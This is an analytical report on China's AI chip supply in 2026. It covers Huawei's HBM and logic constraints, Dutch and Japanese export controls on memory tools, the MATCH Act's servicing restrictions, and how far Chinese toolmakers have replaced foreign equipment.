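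Small changes to these inputs affect the estimate substantially. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, as CSIS's sources reported for the 910C, the leftover stacks would yield about 215,000 chips instead of 280,000. If Huawei's share of the stockpile was 70 per cent, they would yield 150,000.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese memory supply on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, a wafer takes five months to become memory in a finished Ascend, so only wafers that CXMT started by about July count towards 2026. Treating the forecasts as year-end levels and allowing for this lag cuts the number of chips by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's.

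The 240,000 chips would contain just under 1 million Chinese stacks, at four per 950DT, and even that may be too many. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3, the generation that suits the 950DT, in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. According to Reuters, Huawei says the 950DT uses its own memory technology but has not disclosed who makes it or where. Two days after Downing's article, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a new HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products, though a better design would not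 by itself give Huawei more stacks.

### Smuggled memory and rising prices

The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves (summarised in Stan, *HBM smuggling*, 2026). Huawei plans to launch the chip in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If The Information is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese HBM to replace the stockpile in time.

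The report describes one route for smuggling HBM into China. The American ban covers HBM sold on its own, but if the memory is attached to a processor, the rules assess the package by the processor's performance. One smuggler therefore designs processors that are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Korean memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processor. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous dealers, and nobody has reported how much memory enters China this way.

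A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 at that price, over 40% of the roughly $37,000 Huawei now asks for the whole card. Epoch AI converted the distributors' revenue into an amount of memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. That price is consistent with the broker's earlier figure but is only about a tenth of the recent one, so the same money may now buy far less smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

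Export controls explain only part of the rise in HBM prices, because HBM is scarce worldwide. Reuters' sources said that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay. That premium is a better measure of the American ban's effect than the price rise.

### Do logic dies still limit the total?

Epoch AI's model assumes that memory is scarcer than logic, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. Epoch AI notes that its forecasts based on Chinese HBM would be upper limits if logic or packaging ran short first.

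The 950PR is the best reason to doubt that memory alone limits the number of finished Ascends. Patel and colleagues had written that Huawei would not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei found a use for slower memory in the 950PR. A model first processes the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, and then generates the answer, which requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly. The 950PR does the first job, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does the second.

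The two versions share the same logic dies, so Huawei could use any spare dies to make more 950PRs until customers stopped wanting them. Customers apparently still want them, since the price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, according to Reuters. The 910C, which has eight stacks of HBM, rose by a smaller percentage, from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan. Something other than HBM therefore seems to limit the supply of 950PRs, possibly logic dies, packaging or the ordinary memory that the chip uses.

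This argument depends on Epoch AI being right about the 950PR's memory. Huawei calls it a proprietary form of HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. If Huawei's label is accurate, a shortage of HBM could limit production of all its chips.

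Competition for SMIC's wafers also suggests that logic is scarce. Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers seeking SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity. JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon would get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested. One million Ascend 950s would take roughly 4,000 to 11,500 wafers a month, depending on yield, and Huawei's newest phone chips use the same N+3 process. SMIC could probably supply that many wafers for Ascends, but only by taking a sizeable part of its advanced capacity away from other products.

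JP Morgan also estimated that SMIC takes about six months to turn a wafer into finished 910C dies, and that packaging and assembly take two more. This delay reduces output only while SMIC is expanding. If the number of wafers SMIC started for Ascends rose steadily from 7,000 to 14,000 a month over a year, the chips completed in December would come from wafers started in April, when the rate was only about 9,000. Much of the capacity SMIC adds in 2026 therefore won't yield finished Ascends until 2027.

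Packaging may be a third limit. Bloomberg's sources said the difficulty of joining two dies in a 910C partly explained Huawei's persistent shortage, which let Cambricon win customers.

Huawei has confirmed the shortage without fully explaining it. At its annual conference in September 2026, it made what Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) calls "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". It also told customers that a tight supply of components had caused a 60 per cent price rise for the 950DT, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For the 950DT, "components" probably means memory. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of Epoch AI's 950DT estimate for 2026. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reports that the 910C had already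 sold out there by late August. Huawei may have been running out of old Samsung memory or old TSMC dies for that chip.

HBM probably determines how many 950DTs and 910Cs Huawei can make in 2026, while logic or packaging has more influence on the total number of chips. More HBM would let Huawei make some 950DTs in place of 950PRs, which would make its output more useful but raise the number of chips much less. In 2025, more HBM would have meant more chips, because Huawei had dies but not enough memory for them.

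### Which memory tools do the Dutch and Japanese rules cover?

The shortage of foreign HBM was caused by a US ban, not by the Dutch and Japanese controls, and the memory came from South Korea. The Dutch and Japanese controls can affect only how quickly China makes its own HBM, which depends above all on CXMT.

To make HBM, a factory produces DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, but adds vertical wires called through-silicon vias by etching narrow holes into the silicon and filling them with metal. It then thins the wafer, cuts it into dies and bonds several of them in a stack on a base die, which handles the signals going in and out.

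CXMT needs Dutch or Japanese licences mainly for the tools that make the DRAM itself. It uses immersion scanners, all of which have required a Dutch licence since September 2024, but it does not yet need EUV. Its current process is good enough for HBM3, according to Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, and multi-patterning could probably take it two generations further. Micron, the American memory maker, got that far before it adopted EUV, and then used it for only one layer.

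Japan's list also covers etching tools used to make DRAM. Each memory cell stores its charge in a deep, narrow hole, which in recent DRAM generations has been at least 40 times as deep as it is wide. Japan requires a licence for tools that can etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. The Dutch rule on deposition tools for transistor metals may matter too, because CXMT is struggling to introduce a new type of transistor gate that uses such metals. Zakaria attributes that trouble to inexperience and expects Chinese etching and deposition tools to be adequate. But he reports that China meets only about 15 per cent of its needs for advanced etching tools and 5 to 10 per cent for deposition tools, so CXMT probably still depends heavily on foreign machines for both.

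Both governments leave most of the stacking tools alone:

| Step | Dutch or Japanese suppliers | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Printing DRAM layers | ASML, Nikon | Yes for immersion scanners; the Netherlands withholds EUV |
| Etching the cells' deep holes | Tokyo Electron | Yes, above a depth-to-width ratio of 30 |
| Etching through-silicon vias | Tokyo Electron | No |
| Filling the vias with metal | Tokyo Electron | Controlled, but it is unclear whether Japan's rules apply |
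| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi | No |

The entries for stacking come from Epoch AI, which lists the controls on each step but does not always distinguish between countries' rules. METI's summary supports most of these entries, since no category in its 2023 list includes thinning, cutting or bonding.

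Etching the through-silicon vias is the clearest case in which Japan permits what the United States restricts. Epoch AI lists etchers from the American company Lam Research as controlled and those from Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled, and Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can still buy leading equipment for this step from Japan. Japan's controls do not cover this step because the holes are only 10 to 17 times as deep as they are wide, well below its threshold. They are 3 to 5 micrometres wide, in a die thinned to about 50 micrometres.

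The Dutch company Besi is free to sell its hybrid bonders, which join dies directly, copper to copper, to China. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. These machines matter less for today's HBM, which mostly uses solder, than for later memory and for Huawei's plan to stack logic dies. Zakaria says no export control covers the bonders that CXMT needs now, but Patel and colleagues say CXMT can't freely buy the latest ones from the South Korean firm Hanmi, though it could work more slowly with older machines.

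The Dutch and Japanese controls probably explain little of the HBM shortage in 2026. CXMT could already process more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025 and used only about 5,000 for HBM at the end of that year. It could move existing capacity to HBM without buying another scanner if it had the equipment to make the vias and stack the dies. Tom's Hardware expected those later steps to limit China's HBM supply more than DRAM die production would. In forecasting that CXMT will use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, SemiAnalysis assumes that the present controls won't stop it.

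CXMT's yield is a more immediate problem. Some experts told Zakaria that less than 40 per cent of its HBM3 would work until the second half of 2026, partly because CXMT is adopting a difficult bonding method from SK Hynix. The factory heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a compound. SK Hynix gets its compound from the Japanese company Namics under an exclusive contract, so CXMT can't buy it, even though no export rule forbids the sale.

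The lack of EUV should start to matter with HBM4E, three versions after the HBM3 that CXMT is trying to produce. Zakaria expects its DRAM dies to be very hard to make without EUV. Its base die would also need an advanced logic process, so CXMT would probably have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

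## Would the machines already in China run without foreign servicing?

Most of the machines would probably keep running for a year or more, but with more downtime and lower yields on the most advanced chips. Chinese factories have run American etching, deposition and inspection machines largely without American engineers since October 2022, and SMIC expanded its 7 nm production during that time. Chinese factories have no comparable experience with ASML's immersion scanners, which are harder to maintain and replace.

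### What servicing involves

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of an American bill that would restrict this work. Servicing as defined in the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), also includes installation, software updates, training, process adjustments and remote help.

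A scanner needs regular servicing because its parts wear out and its calibration drifts. Its 193 nm light comes from an excimer laser, which sends an electric discharge through a gas. The discharge gradually spoils the gas and wears out the chamber, so engineers have to replace both. The lens warms up and changes shape slightly during exposure, and the stage that carries the wafer has to return to the same position to within about a nanometre. Software corrects for lens distortion and stage errors, but it relies on reference measurements that engineers have to keep up to date. In an etcher, the plasma that removes film from the wafer also erodes parts of the chamber. The factory replaces those parts regularly, then runs test wafers until the machine etches at its normal rate again.

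ASML doesn't make every part of its machines. Their lasers come from its subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem for China than labour.

### How quickly would performance fall?

Published estimates of how long the machines would last without foreign servicing range from one year to several, and none comes with data. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months but cites no source. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, expects a service ban to make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years".

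Downtime is the easier problem for a factory to solve, because it can use more scanners. Under SemiAnalysis' cautious assumptions, a factory starting 45,000 wafers a month needs 33 scanners if each runs 70 per cent of the time. If poor maintenance cut that to 50 per cent, the factory would need 46, and China has several hundred.

Extra machines can't make up for lost precision. Suppose a scanner's overlay error grows from 1.6 to 3 nm. In a pattern with 20 nm gaps, the worst gaps would shrink by 15 per cent instead of 8, and more dies would fail. The same scanner would still be accurate enough for many older chips. A chipmaker could keep its best machines for 7 nm production and move the others to less demanding work. Total output might then stay steady for some time while the yield of advanced chips fell.

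### What the rules allow now

ChinaTalk reports that Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines in China, including those in advanced factories and models they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in advanced factories. US citizens and residents need an American licence to do such work, even if they work for ASML or Tokyo Electron.

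The Dutch rules also cover software, specially designed parts and some upgrades for the controlled scanners, so ASML presumably needs licences for some of what its engineers install. If so, the Dutch government could disrupt much of the servicing of those scanners by refusing licences, without a new law. According to IO+, it prefers to decide case by case.

### Three hundred machines or fourteen hundred?

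China reportedly has about 1,400 ASML systems of all kinds, including dry scanners for older chips. It has far fewer of the immersion scanners that matter for AI chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 are in operation, worth more than $25 billion. The author, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years of experience in lithography, doesn't explain where the estimate comes from.

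IO+ cites another estimate, from the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories. That figure must refer only to immersion scanners, because China bought nearly 250 DUV scanners of all types from ASML in 2024 alone.

Sales data support a total of about 350. ASML sold about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025. If half went to China, Chinese buyers received 65 that year, on top of roughly 167 between 2022 and 2024. To reach 350, they would need about 118 more from before 2022 and from 2026, which is plausible. ASML services the machines and could settle the question, but the sales data don't show how many immersion scanners are installed in China or how many are still in storage. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

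### When American engineers left

The American rules of October 2022 provide the closest test of whether the machines would run without foreign servicing. Within days, Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. YMTC's most advanced product was set back, but the company kept making memory and by early 2025 was selling a denser generation. The effect of losing service is hard to isolate because YMTC had long prepared for a break with American suppliers and lost access to their new machines at the same time.

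SMIC recovered faster, if it suffered much at all, since it brought its N+2 process to market within a year and kept adding capacity. It took over American machines from other Chinese factories, and the machines' manufacturers could not have helped install them in an advanced plant without a US licence.

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, did much worse. It had only begun trial production when the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint development work, and the plant had almost stopped operating by early 2019. Jinhua had no working process or experienced staff to fall back on. A service ban would therefore probably harm new factories most, such as the plants linked to Huawei, and SMIC's established lines least.

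These cases are weaker evidence about scanners. Chinese companies make etching and deposition tools that are close to what advanced chips require, so they can supply some parts and expertise for American machines, but they have much less to offer for an immersion scanner. Dutch and Japanese engineers also stayed in SMIC's factories after the Americans left and kept their own companies' machines in good order. A ban covering all three countries would end that support.

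Production can also continue at a lower yield, which wafer counts don't measure. Poorly calibrated inspection machines could have lowered SMIC's yield on Ascend dies beyond the effect of the shortage of such machines, though no public data separate the two effects.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in April 2026.

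The first House version would ban the sale of all immersion scanners, "regardless of overlay", anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It would also set a policy of denying licences to supply or service almost any tool at an advanced Chinese factory or at any plant connected with SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong, including plants that make older chips.

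American officials would first ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent rules. If they didn't do so in time, the United States would impose its own by extending the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. The extended rule would cover any machine that contained controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which means nearly all modern machines. The United States could also restrict the use of essential American components in foreign machines.

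The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, a result listed by BillTrack50. The main changes appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | First House version | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
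| Sales to the listed factories | Licence required; policy of denial | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those factories | Licence required; policy of denial | Licence required; no stated presumption |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The substitute differs greatly on servicing, because a government could let ASML's engineers keep working by granting them licences. But a later clause requires officials to certify that they review service applications "under the same standard", and it is not quite clear whether this means the presumption of denial that applies to sales. Freifeld of Reuters reported that the revised bill also dropped a countrywide restriction on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make.

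The Senate bill is stricter. Its sponsors say it gives allies 150 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and @lithos_graphein writes that it would cut off servicing. ChinaTalk calls the two chambers' bills identical in substance, but that can't be true of the committee's version, which gives allies 240 days and has a looser rule on servicing. ChinaTalk also describes the controls as nearly permanent, although both House texts expire after five years.

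### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In June its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered the softer terms as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July the managers of the Senate version planned to include the act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

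That was too optimistic. By 8 December, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego was saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for tighter controls of some kind.

The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants to set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned two days of talks in Washington from 9 December. Dutch members of parliament back the government, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), and the EU's trade commissioner has said allies should agree on such restrictions together. The Japanese government has said much less, although the bill would also affect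 Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts because of another country's sanctions, IO+ reports. As a result, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law.

### Would a service ban work?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand, and ASML would lose control of them. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, whose customers kept running their factories, according to *光刻机巨头* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. He didn't name the companies, but SMIC's experience with American tools fits his description.

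He is probably right about the labour. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers for China locally, often through subcontractors. Those engineers would still live near the factories and could work for a new employer, though they would lose ASML's software updates, technical support and the specialists it sends from abroad. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already copy parts for many tools, but ChinaTalk found no agreement on how long China could keep scanners running this way.

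Chinese chipmakers could also take some scanners apart to repair others. Dismantling one in four of 350 machines would leave about 260, far more than the 11 to 44 needed to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month. But this works best for parts that seldom fail, because lasers and other components wear out in every machine and would often be worn in the dismantled ones too. Many of the scanners also belong to memory makers and factories that make older chips, which would not give them up willingly.

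Servicing gives ASML less control than Fouquet suggests. It lets ASML see how customers use its machines, but that limits what China can do with them only if ASML or the Dutch government acts on the information. The House Select Committee suspected that Chinese firms were diverting scanners to advanced production during years when ASML was servicing the machines.

*Lithography War* argues that a ban would help China build its own scanners. Chinese toolmakers, above all Shanghai Aishengna, would be free to service ASML's machines and copy them part by part. They would also gain access to data from the machines that even the factories can't see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. According to @lithos_graphein, continued exports of some immersion scanners keep Chinese competitors out of the market, because chipmakers prefer proven machines.

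This is a serious objection, but the precedents offer little evidence for or against it. Owners in China can already study a machine's parts if they are willing to sacrifice it. A service ban would give them a strong reason to do so and perhaps access to the data. Whether that would save a Chinese toolmaker one year or ten depends on how much of ASML's advantage lies in the data and how much in suppliers and manufacturing skill, which a copied machine does not provide. The engineer's own view that China is far from making advanced scanners suggests that copying would take a long time.

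Most people in this dispute have something to gain. ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, and its forecasts of failure also protect its sales. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That figure probably includes lost sales of new machines, because Chinese customers spent only about €1.3 billion on servicing and upgrades in 2024, equal to 4 per cent of ASML's total revenue in 2025. American toolmakers want their competitors to face the same limits as they do. FDD Action campaigns for the bill, and a short, confident estimate of how soon machines would fail helps its case. It is unclear who employs @lithos_graphein, whose preferred policy would suit ASML.

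### How much does servicing weaken the controls?

Continued servicing has probably had little effect on how many wafers SMIC can start, because SMIC had more scanners than it needed. CSIS's sources thought the scanners were sufficient for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. If a service ban had cut the share of time each scanner runs from 70 to 50 per cent, they would still have supported about 61,000 wafers a month, three times SMIC's 7 nm capacity in early 2025.

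The effect would grow as machines wore out. If 15 per cent of the scanners also became unusable each year, the 61,000 would fall to 52,000 after one year and 44,000 after two. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach about 44,000 by the end of 2025, so on the higher estimates of its capacity, SMIC would run short of scanners in the second year. On the lower estimates, the shortage would come several years later. The 15 per cent is an assumption, and nobody outside ASML and its customers has the failure records needed to measure the real rate.

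Without foreign servicing, yield would probably fall sooner than wafer output. If SMIC got 12 good Ascend dies from a wafer instead of 16, it would lose a quarter of its supply of those dies while processing the same number of wafers. The Dutch and Japanese governments have limited how many machines China can add, but they have allowed ASML and Tokyo Electron to maintain the existing ones, which helps preserve what those machines can do. The effect measured so far is therefore that of restricting sales alone. Withdrawing support as well would have a larger effect, and the difference would most likely be modest up to 2026 and grow each year after that.

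## How far have other suppliers replaced the restricted tools?

Chinese toolmakers supplied between a quarter and a third of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in 2023. They have gained most in etching, deposition and cleaning, mainly on lines for older chips. Chinese chipmakers are only starting to test domestic immersion scanners, and no Chinese EUV machine is known to have made a chip.

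### A quarter or a third?

CSIS calculated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6 per cent, by value, of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, and 3.2 per cent of the equipment sold worldwide. The research firm Sanford Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 per cent. More recent estimates are higher but differ just as much:

| Estimate | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
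| CSIS | – | 9.6% | – | – |
| Sanford Bernstein | – | 15% | – | – |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | – | – | 25% | 35% |
| Yole Group | 8% | – | – | 23.2% |

The association's figures come from TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026), which gives the target as 30 per cent. The lower series comes from *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) by Yole Group, a French market research firm that expects the share to reach 39 per cent by 2030.

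The association may be counting the number of machines instead of their value. It says Chinese companies supplied 18 per cent of lithography purchases in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). ASML alone sold China roughly €8 billion of new systems that year, so 18 per cent by value would mean Chinese lithography sales of about €1.8 billion. That is hard to reconcile with data from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which show Dutch and Japanese companies holding 96 per cent of the world lithography market in 2024. Cheap machines for packaging plants could easily make up 18 per cent of the units.

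Company revenues also fit Yole's lower estimate of 23.2 per cent better. Deloitte China put the Chinese equipment market at $55.9 billion in 2025, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026), so a 35 per cent share would be worth nearly $20 billion. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of about $4 billion in the first nine months of the year, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had $0.9 billion in the full year. The other Chinese toolmakers together would have had to sell more than $13 billion of equipment to reach 35 per cent, but about $7 billion to reach Yole's figure.

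The share is likely to keep rising, partly because Beijing now reportedly approves factory expansions only if at least half of the new production equipment is domestic (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Sales made under such a quota are weaker evidence of quality than sales to customers who were free to choose.

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

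Naura and AMEC are the main Chinese makers of etching machines, and both also make deposition tools, as does a smaller company, Piotech. The Chinese association puts the domestic share of purchases above 40 per cent for both types of tool. CSET measured shares of worldwide revenue instead, using company data collected by TechInsights:

| Tool | Main Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019 |
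|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | Naura, AMEC | 11% | +9 points |
| Deposition, all types | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 7% | +5 or 6 points |
| Atomic layer deposition | – | under 1% | none |
| Lithography for older chips (i-line) | SMEE | 4% | little |

China bought about 40 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024. If Chinese toolmakers sold almost everything at home, they would have had a little over a quarter of the Chinese market for dry etchers and about a sixth of the market for deposition tools. AMEC's revenue grew by more than 30 per cent in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers' sales grew at that rate in a flat market, their share of etching would come close to the association's figure of 40 per cent, but their share of deposition would remain well below it.

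There is much less evidence about which chips these tools make. In late 2024 CSIS found that Chinese equipment was still almost entirely confined to older processes, though its industry sources said the tools had become more competitive there. AMEC says customers have installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). One machine can have several chambers, and the total covers all kinds of chips. AMEC has long reported that customers run its etchers on lines as advanced as 5 nm. But an advanced line has dozens of etching steps of varying difficulty, so this could be true even if AMEC's machines handle only one of the easier steps.

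SMIC took over used American machines from other Chinese factories, which suggests that Chinese tools couldn't yet do all the harder steps. It would probably have ordered new machines from Naura or AMEC if equally good ones had been available. Zakaria's low estimates of China's self-sufficiency in advanced etching and deposition equipment are also consistent with this.

Chinese companies are nearly absent from atomic layer deposition. This matters most for a factory without EUV, because side-wall patterning depends on very even films. Dutch and Japanese companies are among the leading suppliers of the machines that deposit these films, and both governments restrict exports of some of them.

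Cleaning tools have been easier to replace. ACM Research, a US-listed company that does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary, expects revenue of up to $1.18 billion in 2026, about 30 per cent more than in 2025. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm TrendForce who ranks cleaning with etching and deposition as the areas where Chinese tools have spread furthest. But Yole places wet cleaning behind etching and deposition, among the tools that are "advancing steadily".

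### Coating, developing and inspection

Chinese factories have had less reason to replace Tokyo Electron's machines for applying and developing resist on wafers, because Japan's 2023 list covers only the machines designed for EUV. The main Chinese maker is Kingsemi, which Naura took control of in 2025. Its machines are used mostly for older processes, and none of the market studies reports its share separately.

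Inspection and measurement tools are a bigger problem. The Chinese association puts the domestic share at 25 per cent, but Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) names high-end measurement and lithography as remaining weaknesses. CSIS's sources blamed SMIC's low yields on a shortage of inspection and measurement tools. A Chinese machine that finds large defects on a 28 nm wafer counts towards the domestic share, but may be of little use for detecting a 2 nm misalignment.

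SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, hopes to fill several of these gaps. It showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including etching, deposition and measuring machines, and reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders by September. It has not shown that any of these tools works in volume production at 7 nm. Its link to Huawei may put off some buyers, since other Chinese chip companies are wary of Huawei's growing power over the industry, according to the journal American Affairs.

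### Chinese scanners: on sale, on trial and in the laboratory

Reports of a Chinese lithography breakthrough often mix up machines at very different stages. At the end of 2026 the main ones were:

| Machine | Maker | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners for packaging and for the oldest chips | SMEE and its spin-off AMIES | Regular sales |
| Dry scanner, 110 nm resolution | SMEE | One known government contract, December 2025 |
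| Dry scanner, 90 nm class (SSA600) | SMEE | Disputed; few if any sales to chip factories |
| Immersion scanner, 28 nm class (SSA800) | SMEE | Announced in 2023; no known use in a factory |
| Immersion scanner, 28 nm class | Aishengna, with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | First machines built for factory trials |
| EUV scanner | State project coordinated by Huawei | Prototype that produces light but no chips |

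SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002, was for two decades China's main hope in lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that its 90 nm machine was in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) finds that the machine has had no commercial success since SMEE built a prototype in 2011. The study's account is more convincing because it traces SMEE's sales record and finds that customers have used SMEE's machines mostly for packaging. SMEE's government contract also supports this account, since the 110 nm machine it promised has an overlay of 15 nm, ten times the limit the Dutch rules use to separate out the more precise immersion scanners.

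In November 2026 SMEE presented new scanners for chip factories and packaging plants. It claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components in the chip-factory scanners are Chinese and that they are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Local parts would protect SMEE from foreign controls, but they don't make a scanner precise or fast enough for advanced chips.

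### Five immersion scanners

Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate founded in 2022, has come closer to replacing ASML. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025, and the Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026).

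Reuters' source said the scanners needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Reuters wrote on 29 July that Aishengna would deliver them during 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published a day later, reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. In either case, the factories are still validating the scanners. Reuters' term "mass-producing" refers to Aishengna building the scanners, not to anyone making chips with them in volume.

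Five machines are few compared with the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML sells worldwide each year, but they could matter a good deal to China's advanced lines. At the speed SemiAnalysis cautiously assumes, with 70 per cent utilisation and 40 to 60 exposures per wafer, the 25 scanners planned for 2026 and 2027 could support 35,000 to 52,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, which is probably more than SMIC makes today. This estimate depends on the new Chinese scanners being as fast, reliable and accurate as older ASML ones, and Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. If the scanners spent half their time under repair, or aligned layers too poorly for multi-patterning, they would be useful mainly for 28 nm chips.

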